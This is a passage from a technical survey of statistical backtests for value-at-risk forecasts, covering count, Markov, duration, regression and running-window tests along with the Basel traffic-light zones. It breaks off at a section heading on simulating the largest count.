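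The count test has the opposite fault. Its statistic, LRuc, is 5.03 for a record with no hits and 5.50 for one with seven. A correct forecaster has no hits with probability 8.1% and seven or more with probability 1.4%. A cut-off slightly above 5.03 therefore rejects 1.4% of correct forecasters, one slightly below it rejects 9.5%, and no cut-off gives a rate between the two. The chi-square value of 3.84 gives the 9.5% rate, which Lopez also found in 10,000 simulated records. The 5% cut-off that Lopez took from the simulations, 5.025, is the value of LRuc when there are no hits.

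For the joint test in the same setting, a record without hits has an LRcc of 5.01, which is below the 5% cut-off of 5.99 but above the 10% cut-off of 4.61. In Lopez's simulations, the nominal 5% test rejected 1.1% of correct forecasts and the nominal 10% test rejected 11.8%. Most of the difference comes from forecasters with no hits for a year, who pass at the 5% level but fail at the 10% level.

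Published figures for these error rates can look contradictory because researchers treat records without hits differently. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, report that the nominal 5% count test rejects only 1.3% to 1.6% of correct 1% forecasts over 250 days, compared with Lopez's 9.5%. They excluded every simulated record for which they could not compute a statistic, including those without hits, which produce most of Lopez's rejections.

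Longer records help the count test more than the joint one. In the simulations by Dumitrescu and colleagues, the count test's rejection rate was between 5.0% and 5.7% with 1,000 days at either coverage rate. The joint test for a 1% forecast still rejected only about 3% of the time with 1,500 days, although its nominal level was 5%. For a 5% forecast, its rejection rate rose from just under 6% with 1,000 days to more than 7% with 1,250. Records without adjacent pairs can explain the rise. If 50 hits in 1,000 days include no adjacent pair, LRind is about 5.3, below the joint cut-off of 5.99. If 62 hits in 1,250 days include none, LRind is about 6.5, so the joint test rejects even though the outcome is harmless.

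A small inconsistency in the formula can distort the rejection rate as much as the chi-square approximation does. Berkowitz and colleagues found that the joint test with the 10% chi-square cut-off rejected 20.9% of correct 5% forecasts over 1,000 days. Dumitrescu and colleagues trace such excessive rejection to the first day of the record, which earlier studies counted in the likelihood under the null but not in the likelihood under the Markov alternative. If the first day has a hit, the mismatch adds −2 ln p, or 5.99 for a 5% forecast, to LRcc. That equals the 5% cut-off, so the test rejects almost any record that opens with a hit. When Dumitrescu and colleagues counted the same days in both likelihoods, the excessive rejection largely disappeared.

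### Monte Carlo p-values

Because the null hypothesis has no unknown parameter, a tester can dispense with the chi-square distribution and simulate the correct one. Christoffersen and Pelletier use a method developed by the econometrician Jean-Marie Dufour. It works as follows:

1. Compute the statistic for the observed record and call it LR₀.
2. Simulate N records of the same length, each consisting of independent hits with probability p. Christoffersen and Pelletier use N = 9,999.
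3. Compute the same statistic for every simulated record, with the same rules for awkward cases such as a record in which no hit follows a hit.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the N + 1 records, including the observed one.
5. Count the simulated records with a statistic above LR₀. Add those with a statistic equal to LR₀ whose random number is at least as large as that of the observed record.
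6. Add one to this count and divide by N + 1. The result is the p-value.

In symbols, if A simulated values exceed LR₀ and B tied values win the draw, the p-value is (A + B + 1)/(N + 1). (The formula in Christoffersen and Pelletier's working paper has a "less than" sign where it needs "less than or equal to", so a program that copies it will count some ties twice.)

The method is exact because, if the forecasts are correct, the observed record comes from the same distribution as the N simulated ones. Once random numbers have broken any ties, the observed record is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With 9,999 simulated records, the test rejects at the 5% level when the observed record ranks in the top 500 of 10,000. The probability of a false alarm is therefore exactly 5%, however short the record and however rare the hits. It would still be exactly 5% with only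 19 simulated records, where the test rejects only if the observed record ranks first out of 20, but the p-value would then depend heavily on which 19 records the computer drew.

In the count test, for example, suppose a 1% forecast has no hits in 250 days. About 1.4% of the simulated records, those with seven or more hits, have a larger LRuc, and another 8.1% tie with the observed one. The p-value lies between 1.4% and 9.5%, depending on the random number that breaks the ties, and is below 5% in about 45% of cases. The test therefore rejects about 45% of the records without hits and all those with seven or more, for a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

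The disadvantage is that two testers with the same data can reach different conclusions. To avoid this, a tester can count every tie against rejection, which makes the p-value 9.5% for everyone. The false-alarm rate then drops to 1.4%, and the test loses power.

A simulated p-value can differ considerably from the chi-square p-value even with a few years of data. Berkowitz and colleagues tested 1% forecasts for four trading desks at a large international bank. One desk had a single hit in 623 days, when about six were expected, and an LRcc of 6.85. The p-value was 3.3% under the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and 1.8% in their simulations.

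The simulated records must go through the same selection as the real one. Christoffersen and Pelletier discard samples with fewer than two hits, reasoning that a risk manager would probably not begin testing without at least a couple. This is harmless if the tester also discards such records from the simulation. Otherwise the observed record, which must have at least two hits, is compared with records that could never have been tested.

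### Exact p-values for a given number of hits

The simulation assumes that hits occur at the stated rate p. This suits LRuc and LRcc, whose null hypotheses include that rate. LRind is meant to test independence at any constant rate, so if the forecaster's true rate is 3%, records simulated at 1% are the wrong comparison. The tester can avoid this problem by shuffling the observed hits among the days. If the hits are independent, every placement is equally likely, whatever the rate.

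For short records, the possible placements of hits can be counted instead of simulated. Three hits can fall among 250 days in 2,573,000 ways, and at least two hits are adjacent in 61,504 of them. The exact p-value for a record with one adjacent pair is therefore 2.4%. The chi-square approximation is surprisingly close, at 2.0%. Simulating records with a 1% hit rate gives about 0.8%, because many simulated records have too few hits to form a pair, and those with four or more need at least two pairs to match the observed statistic. The test rejects independence at the 5% level with any of the three p-values, but at the 1% level only with the simulated one.

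Exact calculations of this kind are standard for contingency tables, which cross-classify observations by two characteristics, as the table of four transition counts in the previous section does. Kenneth Wallis made this connection in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, published in its final form in 2003. The article recasts the tests in Pearson's form and calculates exact p-values. Dumitrescu and colleagues credit it with making exact p-values available for the likelihood-ratio statistics in small samples.

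The usual exact method for a two-by-two table is Fisher's test. *Calculation for Fisher's Exact Test* explains that the test finds the probability of the observed table among all tables with the same row and column totals. For the record with three hits, it gives a p-value of 3.6% instead of 2.4%. The p-values differ because Fisher's test treats the rows and columns as separate classifications, and so allows a table in which all three hits follow a hit. This is impossible in a time series, because the first hit has no earlier hit to follow. The difference shrinks as the number of hits grows.

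Small samples were a practical concern for Wallis because he was evaluating inflation forecasts, which arrive quarterly rather than daily. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands widen with the forecast horizon to show the range of likely outcomes. A fan chart gives a whole probability distribution, not just one quantile. One can test it by dividing the possible outcomes into several classes with known forecast probabilities and comparing the observed and expected counts in each class. A hit sequence is the special case with two classes.

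Wallis found that the Bank's forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for a year ahead were less so. The fan charts widened too quickly, so the Bank exaggerated its uncertainty about the more distant future, and it also overstated the risk of high inflation. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, extended the data to the end of 2003 and similarly found that the central forecasts were unbiased but the densities substantially overstated the uncertainty. Outcomes therefore fell outside the outer bands too rarely. A bank with too few VaR hits also overstates its risk, and a two-sided test of the hit count can detect this.

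### The Basel zones

The best-known acceptance band in official use is one-sided. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorts banks into three zones by the number of hits against their 1% VaR in the last 250 trading days. Up to four hits put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* derives the limits from binomial probabilities, assuming a true hit rate of 1%. The amber zone begins at the first count for which the probability of that many hits or fewer reaches 95%. This count is five, because the probability is 89.22% for four hits or fewer and 95.88% for five or fewer. Since five hits already count as amber, a correct forecaster has a 10.8% probability of entering the amber or red zone, more than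 the 5% that the 95% threshold might suggest. The red zone begins where the cumulative probability reaches 99.99%, and a correct forecaster reaches it with a probability of about 0.03%.

The Committee's own figures show why it wanted two limits.

| True hit rate | Probability of 5 or more hits | Probability of 10 or more hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
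| 4% | 97.3% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

A single limit at five hits would penalize about one in nine banks with correct models every year. A limit at ten would almost never penalize these banks, but it would fail to catch 97% of the banks whose hit rate is twice what they state. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold and made the penalty rise gradually through the amber zone.

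The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current *Internal models approach* uses the number of hits to set a multiplier in the capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 at five hits to 1.92 at nine, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model. (When the rule took effect in 1998, the scale ran from 3 to 4.) The size of the increases has a statistical basis. Five hits in 250 days suggest that the bank's 1% quantile is really a 2% quantile. If losses are normally distributed, the true 1% quantile is about 1.14 times as far out, and the increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is a factor of about 1.13. Fatter tails would require a larger correction, which the Committee took into account when it set the steps.

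The rule is stricter than a plain count in some respects. The bank compares its VaR with both its actual profit or loss and the hypothetical result of leaving the previous day's positions unchanged, and the larger number of hits applies. A day with a missing VaR or result also counts as a hit. Individual trading desks have separate limits. A desk with more than 12 hits in a year against its 1% VaR, or more than 30 against its 2.5% VaR, must use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. These limits are lenient as statistical tests, since a correct 1% forecast with independent hits would exceed 12 in only about two years in a million.

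None of these limits depends on when the hits occur. Five hits give a multiplier of 1.70 whether they fall on consecutive days or are spread over the year, although five independent hits in a year would fall on consecutive days only about three times in 100 million. Banks must document and explain every hit and may run further tests, but the rule does not require a test of independence.

The binomial probabilities behind the zones assume independent hits. Suppose instead that a bank's hits come only in runs of five consecutive days, and that these runs start at random, with an average hit rate of 1%. The bank then has half a run per year on average. About 39% of years contain at least one run, which puts the bank in the amber zone or beyond, and about 9% contain two or more, which puts it in the red zone. With independent hits, these figures would be 10.8% and 0.03%. Clustering thus makes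 a bank with the right average hit rate much more likely to incur a penalty, but in the other 61% of years it has no hits and looks faultless.

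## Tests for clustering over longer gaps

In an earlier example, a 1% forecast had ten hits in 37 days, one every fourth day, and LRind was only 0.20 because no two hits were adjacent. To detect such a burst, a test must compare days further apart. Such tests use the waiting times between hits, higher-order Markov chains, or autocorrelations and regressions.

### Waiting times between hits

A duration is the number of days from one hit to the next. Under the null, a duration of d days requires d − 1 days without a hit and then a day with one, so

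P(D = d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) × p.

This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is 1/p, or 20 days for a 5% forecast and 100 days for a 1% forecast. Durations vary widely even when the hits are independent. With a 5% forecast, 23% of durations last five days or less and about 5% last more than 60 days, so a few short gaps are not evidence of clustering.

The hazard is the probability of a hit on day d of a wait, given that the wait has lasted that long. Under the null it equals

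λ(d) = P(D = d) / P(D ≥ d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) × p / (1 − p)^(d−1) = p.

The hazard is therefore constant, and the time since the last hit says nothing about when the next will come.

When hits cluster, turbulent periods produce many short durations and calm periods produce a few very long ones, with too few in between. The hazard then falls as the wait lengthens, because the turbulence is probably still going on soon after a hit but has probably ended after a long quiet spell. Christoffersen and Pelletier confirmed this pattern in a simulation of five million days, in which returns had changing volatility and the thresholds came from historical simulation. They measured the hazard over intervals of 15 days. A correct forecast gives a constant hazard of 14% per interval at a coverage rate of 1%, and 54% at a coverage rate of 5%. The estimated hazard began above these values and then dropped below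 them.

### The Weibull test

To turn a falling hazard into a likelihood-ratio test, Christoffersen and Pelletier needed a family of distributions that includes the null as a special case. They treated time as continuous, so that the exponential distribution takes the place of the geometric one, and chose the Weibull distribution as the alternative. Its density and hazard are

f(D) = a^b × b × D^(b−1) × exp(−(aD)^b),

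λ(D) = a^b × b × D^(b−1).

If b = 1, the hazard is constant at a, and the distribution is exponential with mean 1/a. If b < 1, the hazard falls as the wait gets longer. With b = 0.5, for example, it halves each time the wait quadruples.

If the record starts or ends with a day without a hit, the first or last spell is incomplete because the hit before or after it falls outside the record. Such a spell is censored, meaning that the tester knows only that it lasted at least D days. It contributes the probability of lasting that long, exp(−(aD)^b), to the likelihood, whereas a complete spell of D days contributes its density f(D).

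No formula gives the a and b that maximize the likelihood, so a computer then searches for them. It also searches for the best a with b fixed at 1. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods and has one degree of freedom. A joint test of rate and independence also fixes a at p and has two degrees of freedom.

If the burst of ten hits falls in the middle of its 1,000-day record, there are nine complete durations of four days and two censored spells of 482 days. The best-fitting b is about 0.37 and the statistic is about 27, compared with 0.20 for LRind. As with LRind, overly even spacing also gives a large statistic, so a rejection indicates clustering only if the estimate of b is below 1.

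The test needs at least two hits, and even then it can fail. If the record contains only one complete duration, the likelihood may have no maximum, because the Weibull curve can fit that duration ever more closely by concentrating its probability there. Christoffersen and Pelletier discarded such samples, which made up less than 3% of their simulated records for 1% forecasts over 500 days.

The Weibull test also ignores the order of the durations. It treats ten short complete durations followed by ten long ones the same as short and long ones in alternation. Christoffersen and Pelletier therefore tried a second, autoregressive test, in which the expected length of each duration is ω + α times the length of the previous one, and independence means α = 0. For 1% forecasts from a 250-day window, its rejection rate at the 5% level fell from 15.4% with 500 days of data to 5.9% with 1,500. They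 suspected that their estimates of α were poorly behaved. Their figures do not support Malecka (2021), which describes the autoregressive test as comparing well in power with the Weibull test.

### Correcting for whole days

Durations are whole numbers of days, with a minimum of one, but an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days puts about 5% of its probability below one day. Independent hits therefore appear slightly too regular in the Weibull test. For a very long record of correct 5% forecasts, the best-fitting b is about 1.07 instead of 1, and for 1% forecasts it is about 1.02.

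Simulated p-values correct the rate of false alarms, but they do not restore the lost power. Mild clustering lowers b from 1.07 towards 1, which makes the statistic smaller than it would be for a correct forecast. The test can then reject a faulty forecast less often than a correct one. This probably explains some odd figures that *A simple and focused backtest of value at risk* (Krämer and Wied, 2015) reproduces from an earlier study. With mild clustering and 2,500 days of 5% forecasts, the Weibull test rejected in only 1.0% of the samples at the 5% significance level. For 1% forecasts, where the distortion is smaller, it rejected in 12.6%.

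The remedy is a distribution for whole days. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, replaced the continuous Weibull distribution with its discrete counterpart. One common way to write it is

P(D > d) = (1 − π)^(d^b),

where π is the probability of a hit on the day after a hit. If b = 1, the distribution is geometric, exactly as the null requires. Haas reports that the discrete version has more power in simulations and that its parameters have a clearer meaning for a risk manager.

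Berkowitz and colleagues instead specified the hazard directly, as a × d^(b−1) d days after a hit. The parameter a is the probability of a hit on the day after a hit, and the null is a = p and b = 1. Their "Geometric" test was much more powerful than the Weibull test. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 days of 5% forecasts, it rejected the null 67.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the Weibull test. But its chi-square approximation is too inaccurate to use in short records. With 250 days of correct 1% forecasts, a nominal 10% test rejected in 53% of the samples, so the test needs the simulated p-values described in the previous section.

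### The inequality of durations

Too many short durations and too many long ones make a very unequal collection. Krämer and Wied measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. For n durations with mean d̄, it is

g = Σ |d_i − d_j| / (2 n² d̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. The coefficient is 0 if all durations are equal and approaches 1 if one of them accounts for almost the whole period. For the geometric distribution it equals (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is 0.487 at a coverage rate of 5% and 0.497 at 1%. The burst of ten hits has a coefficient of 0.83.

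Doubling every duration leaves the coefficient unchanged, so the test depends on how the hits are spread and very little on how many there are. Krämer and Wied reject only when the coefficient is too large, so evenly spaced hits pass. They find the critical value by simulating 10,000 records with the same length and number of hits as the real one. They count the wait from the start of the record to the first hit as a complete duration, because under the null a wait has the same distribution whatever day it starts. They leave out the unfinished spell after the last hit.

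Simulations of the Gini test's power used returns with changing volatility but the same forecast threshold every day. When volatility shocks had a half-life of five days, the Gini test at the 5% level detected this fault in 72.8% of records with 1,000 days and a 5% coverage rate. Christoffersen's independence test detected it in 21.7% and the Weibull test in 16.0%. With a half-life of 40 days, volatility varied less and the Gini test's detection rate fell to 18.0%, below the 25.1% for a test based on the sum of squared durations. The Gini test also lost its advantage when there were few hits. For 1% forecasts over 252 days, with the five-day half-life, it rejected in 12.9% of records and Christoffersen's test in 18.1%.

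Malecka (2022), in *Asymptotic properties of duration-based VaR backtests*, reports that the industry has not widely adopted the Gini test or the Geometric test, despite their power. Malecka suggests this may be because the test statistics have no ready-made distributions, and derives approximations to these distributions for long records.

### Markov chains with a longer memory

Another way to detect clustering over several days is to extend Christoffersen's chain to order k, so that the probability of a hit depends on which of the last k days had hits. Each of the 2^k possible histories has its own hit probability, so k = 10 requires 1,024 parameters, far too many to estimate from a record with 50 hits.

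Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A Generalized Markov Framework*, reduces the hit probabilities to two by conditioning only on whether there was a hit in the last k days. The probability of a hit is p_E ("excited") if there was one and p_S ("steady") if there was not. The counts, estimates and likelihood-ratio statistics then have the same formulas as in the first-order test, with "a hit yesterday" replaced by "a hit in the last k days".

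The joint statistic is again the sum of the other two, provided all three leave out the first k days. When k = 1, the test is Christoffersen's.

With k = 5, the burst record has 41 days with a hit in the previous five days, and nine of these 41 are also hits. Only one of the remaining days is a hit. The estimates of p_E and p_S are therefore 22% and 0.1%, and the independence statistic is about 53.

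The tester has to choose k, because the data don't determine it. The test misses slower dependence if k is too small, and the "excited" state becomes too common to be distinctive if k is too large. Under correct 5% forecasts, 40% of days have a hit in the previous ten days and 64% have one in the previous twenty. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20 days, which correspond to one week, two weeks and a month of trading. The tester should choose k before looking at the hits, since trying several values and reporting the best result raises the rate of false alarms.

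Pajhede also proposed a version with a separate probability for each number of days since the last hit, up to k days, and a single probability after that. It amounts to a duration test in which the hazard can take any shape over the first k days. The version has k + 1 probabilities, so independence imposes k restrictions and the joint null k + 1. (The theorem in Pajhede's paper gives k − 1 and k, but its proof arrives at k + 1 for the joint test.)

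Pajhede and Nielsen are the same author, and this is the ten-day test that roughly doubled the rejection rate in Nielsen's simulations with historical simulation forecasts, described earlier. The version with separate probabilities did slightly better for 1% forecasts but could do much worse for 5% forecasts. Even with the right k, the test needs a lot of data. When Pajhede simulated hits with a probability of 3% in the five or ten days after a hit and 1% otherwise, no version of the test detected the clustering in more than half of the 1,000-day records.

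### Dependence at a periodic lag

Suppose that a trading day has 16 half-hours and a forecaster ignores the burst of volatility at the opening. The probability of a hit is 35% in the first half-hour and 3% in each of the others, for an average of 5%. The probability of a hit is about 4% in the half-hour after a hit and about 5% in the half-hour after a non-hit. The first-order test therefore detects almost no dependence, and the slight dependence it detects is the opposite of clustering.

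The modified Markov test of Clements and Taylor compares each period with the same period in the previous cycle instead of the one immediately before it. In the example, the probability of a hit is 17% if there was a hit 16 half-hours earlier and 4.4% if there was not. This contrast is as strong as the one in the clustered record in the section on Markov tests. The likelihood ratio has the same form as before, but its four counts come from pairs of periods 16 apart.

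When they applied the tests to share index futures, the tests led to different conclusions about forecasts from ordinary GARCH models and from GARCH models with a daily cycle.

### Autocorrelations of the hits

The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for time series, does not require the tester to single out one lag. Let r_k be the sample correlation between hits k days apart. The statistic for the first m lags of a record of T days is

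Q = T(T + 2) × Σ r_k² / (T − k), with the sum running from k = 1 to m.

If the hits are independent, the statistic with m lags approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom in long records. Berkowitz and colleagues applied it to hits with m = 1 and m = 5. In the burst record, nine of the ten hits come four days after another hit, so r_4 is about 0.90. The statistic with five lags is about 813, compared with a 5% critical value of 11.07.

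This statistic needs careful interpretation when hits are rare, because a few coincidences can change it greatly. One of the trading desks in the data of Berkowitz and colleagues had four hits in 623 days. The statistic was 0.026 with one lag and 38.6 with five. The five-lag test evidently detected a pattern that the first-order test could not, but its evidence was a single pair of hits a few days apart, which is enough to produce the higher value. The chi-square distribution would give that value a p-value of about three in ten million, whereas the simulated p-value was 0.009. Among the other tests, only the Geometric test rejected the desk's forecasts at the 10% level (p = 0.060), and Christoffersen's joint test gave a p-value of 0.37.

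### The forecaster who ignores the data

The coin-toss example in the first section showed that a forecaster who ignores useful information can still pass every test of the hit sequence. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, described a more extreme forecaster, who never looks at the market. To forecast the 5% quantile of returns, this forecaster draws a random number each morning. With a probability of 5%, the forecaster sets the threshold extremely high, say at +1,000%, and the return is certain to fall below it. On other days the threshold is −1,000%, and a hit is impossible.

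The forecasts contain no information about returns, yet these hits are independent and occur at exactly the right rate. But anyone who sees the day's threshold knows whether there will be a hit.

More realistic forecasters have a milder form of the same fault. A threshold estimated from a few hundred past returns contains random error. A hit is more likely than the forecaster states on days when the error puts the threshold too close to zero, and less likely when it puts the threshold too far from zero. The threshold therefore helps to predict hits, even if past hits do not.

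For this reason Engle and Manganelli include the threshold in their test. Let h_t = I_t − p, which is 1 − p on a day with a hit and −p on any other day. If the forecasts are correct, a regression on earlier information should not explain h_t. In their application, the regressors are a constant, the day's threshold and the last four values of h. The constant detects a wrong hit rate, the lagged values detect clustering, and the threshold detects the useless forecaster.

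To get the statistic, the tester regresses h on these variables by ordinary least squares, adds up the squares of the fitted values and divides by p(1 − p), the variance of a hit under the null. In matrix notation, with one row of X for each day,

DQ = h′X (X′X)⁻¹ X′h / (p(1 − p)).

DQ stands for dynamic quantile. With q regressors, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom in long records. (The article's formula for this case has an additional factor of 1/N, where N is the number of days, which would shrink the statistic to nothing as the record grew.)

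The test is closely related to those in the earlier sections. With only a constant and the previous day's hit as regressors, DQ for the clustered record of 50 hits is 13.4, the same as Pearson's statistic, because the regression fits one rate after hits and another after non-hits. For the useless forecaster, the threshold explains h completely. If there are 50 hits in 1,000 days, the squares of h sum to 47.5 and DQ is 1,000, compared with a 5% critical value of 12.6 for six regressors.

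The tester can add anything else that was known in advance. Engle and Manganelli mention a GARCH estimate of volatility and indicators for each calendar year, which check whether the hit rate was right in every year. For forecasts made outside the estimation sample, the test needs only the thresholds and the outcomes, so a regulator can apply it without knowing the bank's model. If the model was estimated on the same data, the formula needs a correction.

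Their own application shows that the DQ test can reject forecasts even when the number of hits is about right. One of their methods raises the VaR by a fixed amount after each hit and otherwise lowers it slightly. Over 500 days, its 1% forecasts for the S&P 500 had six hits where five were expected, yet the DQ test gave a p-value of 0.0035. This p-value comes from the chi-square approximation and is only rough, because a single pair of hits within four days of each other would add about 15 to the statistic.

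Berkowitz and colleagues used a logit variant of the regression, which keeps the predicted probability of a hit between 0 and 1. The regressors were the previous day's hit and the VaR forecast, and the likelihood-ratio statistic tested whether both coefficients were zero and the constant probability of a hit was p. They also tried the VaR forecasts of all four of the bank's desks as regressors. This version rejected one desk's forecasts with a p-value of 0.040, while the version with only the desk's own VaR gave 0.131. With eleven tests on each of four desks, one such p-value is weak evidence, but it illustrates how the regression can use information that no single hit sequence contains.

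### How often the tests detect historical simulation

Christoffersen and Pelletier measured power using returns simulated from a GARCH model with fat tails, in which losses raise volatility more than gains do. They set the model's parameters to resemble those of a share portfolio and calculated the thresholds by historical simulation with a window of 250 or 500 days. For each setting, they generated 1,000 records of 500 to 1,500 days and tested only for independence, using simulated p-values.

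The Weibull test was the most powerful of their three tests in 58 of the 60 combinations of window, coverage rate, significance level and record length. For 5% forecasts over 1,250 days, at the 1% significance level, it rejected 65.2% of the time with the 250-day window, compared with 29.8% for Christoffersen's Markov test. With the 500-day window the figures were 67.6% and 39.7%. (The article's text assigns the first pair to the 500-day window, but its tables show otherwise.)

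Berkowitz and colleagues later compared more tests on simulated returns modelled on those of the bank's four desks. The thresholds again came from historical simulation with a 250-day window. The tests were joint tests of miss rate and independence at the 10% level, run on 10,000 simulated records for each setting. The table shows the percentage of rejections with 1,000 days of data.

| Coverage rate | Desk | Markov | Weibull | Geometric | Ljung–Box, 5 lags | Regression |
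|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 51.9 | 61.8 |
| 1% | 2 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 42.1 | 36.1 | 53.2 |
| 1% | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 14.6 | 52.6 |
| 1% | 4 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 50.3 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 5% | 1 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 27.6 | 48.7 | 78.4 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| 5% | 3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 51.1 |
| 5% | 4 | 27.8 | 54.0 | 83.8 | 70.5 | 72.9 |

The regression test did best overall. For 1% forecasts, it had the highest rejection rate for every desk and record length. For 5% forecasts, the Geometric test overtook it in longer records for desks 2 and 4, where volatility was most persistent.

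Desk 3's simulated hits hardly cluster, and most tests reject its forecasts less often than the 10% expected for correct forecasts. The regression test still rejects them about half the time. Since it uses the same hits as the other tests, the difference must come mainly from the VaR forecast, probably because of random error in a threshold estimated from 250 days. If so, the regression test has detected a real fault in the forecasts other than clustering. A tester who wants to know whether hits cluster should look separately at the coefficients on the lagged hits.

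The Weibull test looks much weaker here than in the first study, but the returns have different volatility patterns and the tests here are joint ones, which must also allow for chance variation in the hit rate. A risk manager can't assume that the power reported in either table will hold for another portfolio.

### What discarding samples does to the figures

Christoffersen and Pelletier discarded records with fewer than two hits, which also affects their power figures. They did this for all three tests, so the comparison between tests is fair, but the published figures apply only to the records they kept.

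When hits cluster, a record from a calm period may contain no hits, and no test could then reject independence. Leaving such records out raises the measured power, most of all for 1% forecasts and short records. As a result, measured power can fall even when a record has more days or more hits. With the 500-day window, the Markov test at the 5% level rejected 33.2% of the time with 500 days of 1% forecasts, but only 29.4% with 750 days. It rejected 30.1% of the time with 500 days of 5% forecasts, although these contain about five times as many hits.

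The problem is larger with a single year of data. Bücher, Posch and Schmidtke (2018), in *Using the Extremal Index for Value-At-Risk Backtesting*, note that about 28% of 252-day records have at most one hit at a coverage rate of 1%. In simulations by Berkowitz and colleagues with 250 days of 1% forecasts, the Weibull test could be computed for only 67% to 71% of the records, depending on the desk, and the regression test for 86% to 94%. For desk 4, the published rejection rates are 47.1% for the regression test, 40.6% for the Geometric test and 15.9% for the Weibull test. These rates fall to about 41%, 33% and 11% if records for which a test cannot be computed count as non-rejections, as they would for a supervisor who must decide about every bank.

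### Using the size of the misses

Bücher and colleagues repeated the design with GARCH returns and historical simulation, and added newer tests. One of them divides each day's loss by the VaR forecast instead of using only zeros and ones. A ratio above 1 is a hit, and a ratio of 0.95 is a near miss. The test takes the largest ratio in every stretch of 40 consecutive days. If large ratios bunch together, fewer stretches contain one, so these maxima are typically smaller than if the same ratios were scattered.

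The gain was modest for 5% forecasts and very large for 1% forecasts. The table gives the percentage of rejections at the 5% level with 1,000 days of data and a 250-day window.

| Test | 5% forecasts | 1% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Markov (joint) | 40.8 | 19.8 |
| Weibull (joint) | 62.9 | 37.6 |
| Sum of squared durations | 93.8 | 46.9 |
| Maxima of the loss ratios | 98.8 | 98.9 |

The tests based on hits lose much of their power when the coverage rate drops to 1%, because there are only about ten hits. The loss ratios are almost the same at either coverage rate, apart from their scale, so the test based on them loses no power. But this test needs every day's return and forecast, and it rejects correct 1% forecasts too often when average returns are unusually high.

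## Running-window tests

Each test described so far gives one result for a whole record. A supervisor who receives a new forecast and outcome every day also wants a result for the recent past. A running-window test computes a statistic from the most recent m days and updates it daily.

Such a test can also find bursts that the Markov tests miss. Suppose that 1,000 days of 5% forecasts contain 50 hits, 20 of them within a single stretch of 100 days, in which a correct forecaster would expect five. The overall hit rate is still exactly 5%, and if three of the 50 hits come the day after another hit, LRind is only 0.10, as in the earlier example with the same counts.

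### The running count and the running likelihood ratio

The running count on day T is the number of hits in the last m days:

N_T = I_{T−m+1} + … + I_T.

Its likelihood-ratio version is LRuc computed from the same window:

LRuc(T) = 2 [N_T ln(N_T / (mp)) + (m − N_T) ln((m − N_T) / (m(1 − p)))],

where the first term is zero if the window has no hits. With m = 100, LRuc(T) reaches 28.0 at the end of the busy stretch. The statistic reacts to too few hits as well as too many. It exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% critical value, when a window contains ten or more hits and also when it contains none or one.

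A running LRind, which uses the transitions inside the window, does not help here. Even if all three adjacent pairs fall in the busy stretch, the hit rate there is 15% after a hit and about 21% after a day without one, so LRind is about 0.4. When clusters last at least as long as the window, the hit rate changes from one window to the next, which the running count measures directly.

### One cluster, many dates

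Windows that end on consecutive days share m − 1 of their m days, so the count of misses changes by at most one from one day to the next. Under the null, the counts on two dates j days apart have a correlation of 1 − j/m as long as the windows overlap. With m = 100, the correlation is still 0.9 after ten days. The 1,000-day record contains 901 windows of 100 days, but at most ten can be chosen without any two overlapping.

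A single cluster therefore keeps the count high for a long time. If the 20 hits are spread fairly evenly over their 100 days and the other 30 fairly evenly over the remaining 900, the running count stays at ten or more for roughly 120 consecutive dates. Saying that the forecasts failed on 120 dates would be true but misleading, because all those dates reflect the same 20 hits. It is better to report one excursion, with its start, end and highest count.

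Correct forecasts also produce long excursions. A 100-day window has a 2.8% probability of containing ten or more hits, so a 1,000-day record of correct forecasts has on average 25 dates with such a count. These dates occur in about 59% of the records, which have about 43 each on average.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

A pointwise band sets limits that a statistic has a stated probability of reaching on one particular date if the null is true. For a 100-day window chosen in advance, the one-sided limit is 10 hits at the 5% level and 12 at the 1% level. Because the count is a whole number, the actual probabilities of reaching these limits are 2.8% and 0.43%.

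Testing all 901 windows requires a simultaneous band, where the stated probability is that of the statistic leaving the band at least once during the whole period. The simplest way to construct one is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each window gets 5%/901, or about 0.0055%. The probability of 15 or more hits in one window is 0.014% and that of 16 or more is 0.004%, so the test rejects if any window has at least 16 hits. The busy stretch has 20, so the window test rejects the forecasts even with this strict correction, although the Markov test does not.

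The Bonferroni correction adds up each of the 901 windows' probability of reaching the limit. Overlapping windows usually reach it together, so the sum counts the same record more than once, and the true probability of a false alarm is far below 5%.

| Limit (hits in 100 days) | Chance of reaching it in one given window | Chance of reaching it at any time in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 59% |
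| 12 | 0.43% | 17% |
| 13 | 0.15% | 7.2% |
| 14 | 0.046% | 2.7% |
| 16 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

The correct simultaneous limit at the 5% level is thus 14, two hits lower than the Bonferroni limit. The pointwise limits are unsuitable here because a tester who applies the 1% limit of 12 every day will reject about one correct forecaster in six.

### Simulating the largest count

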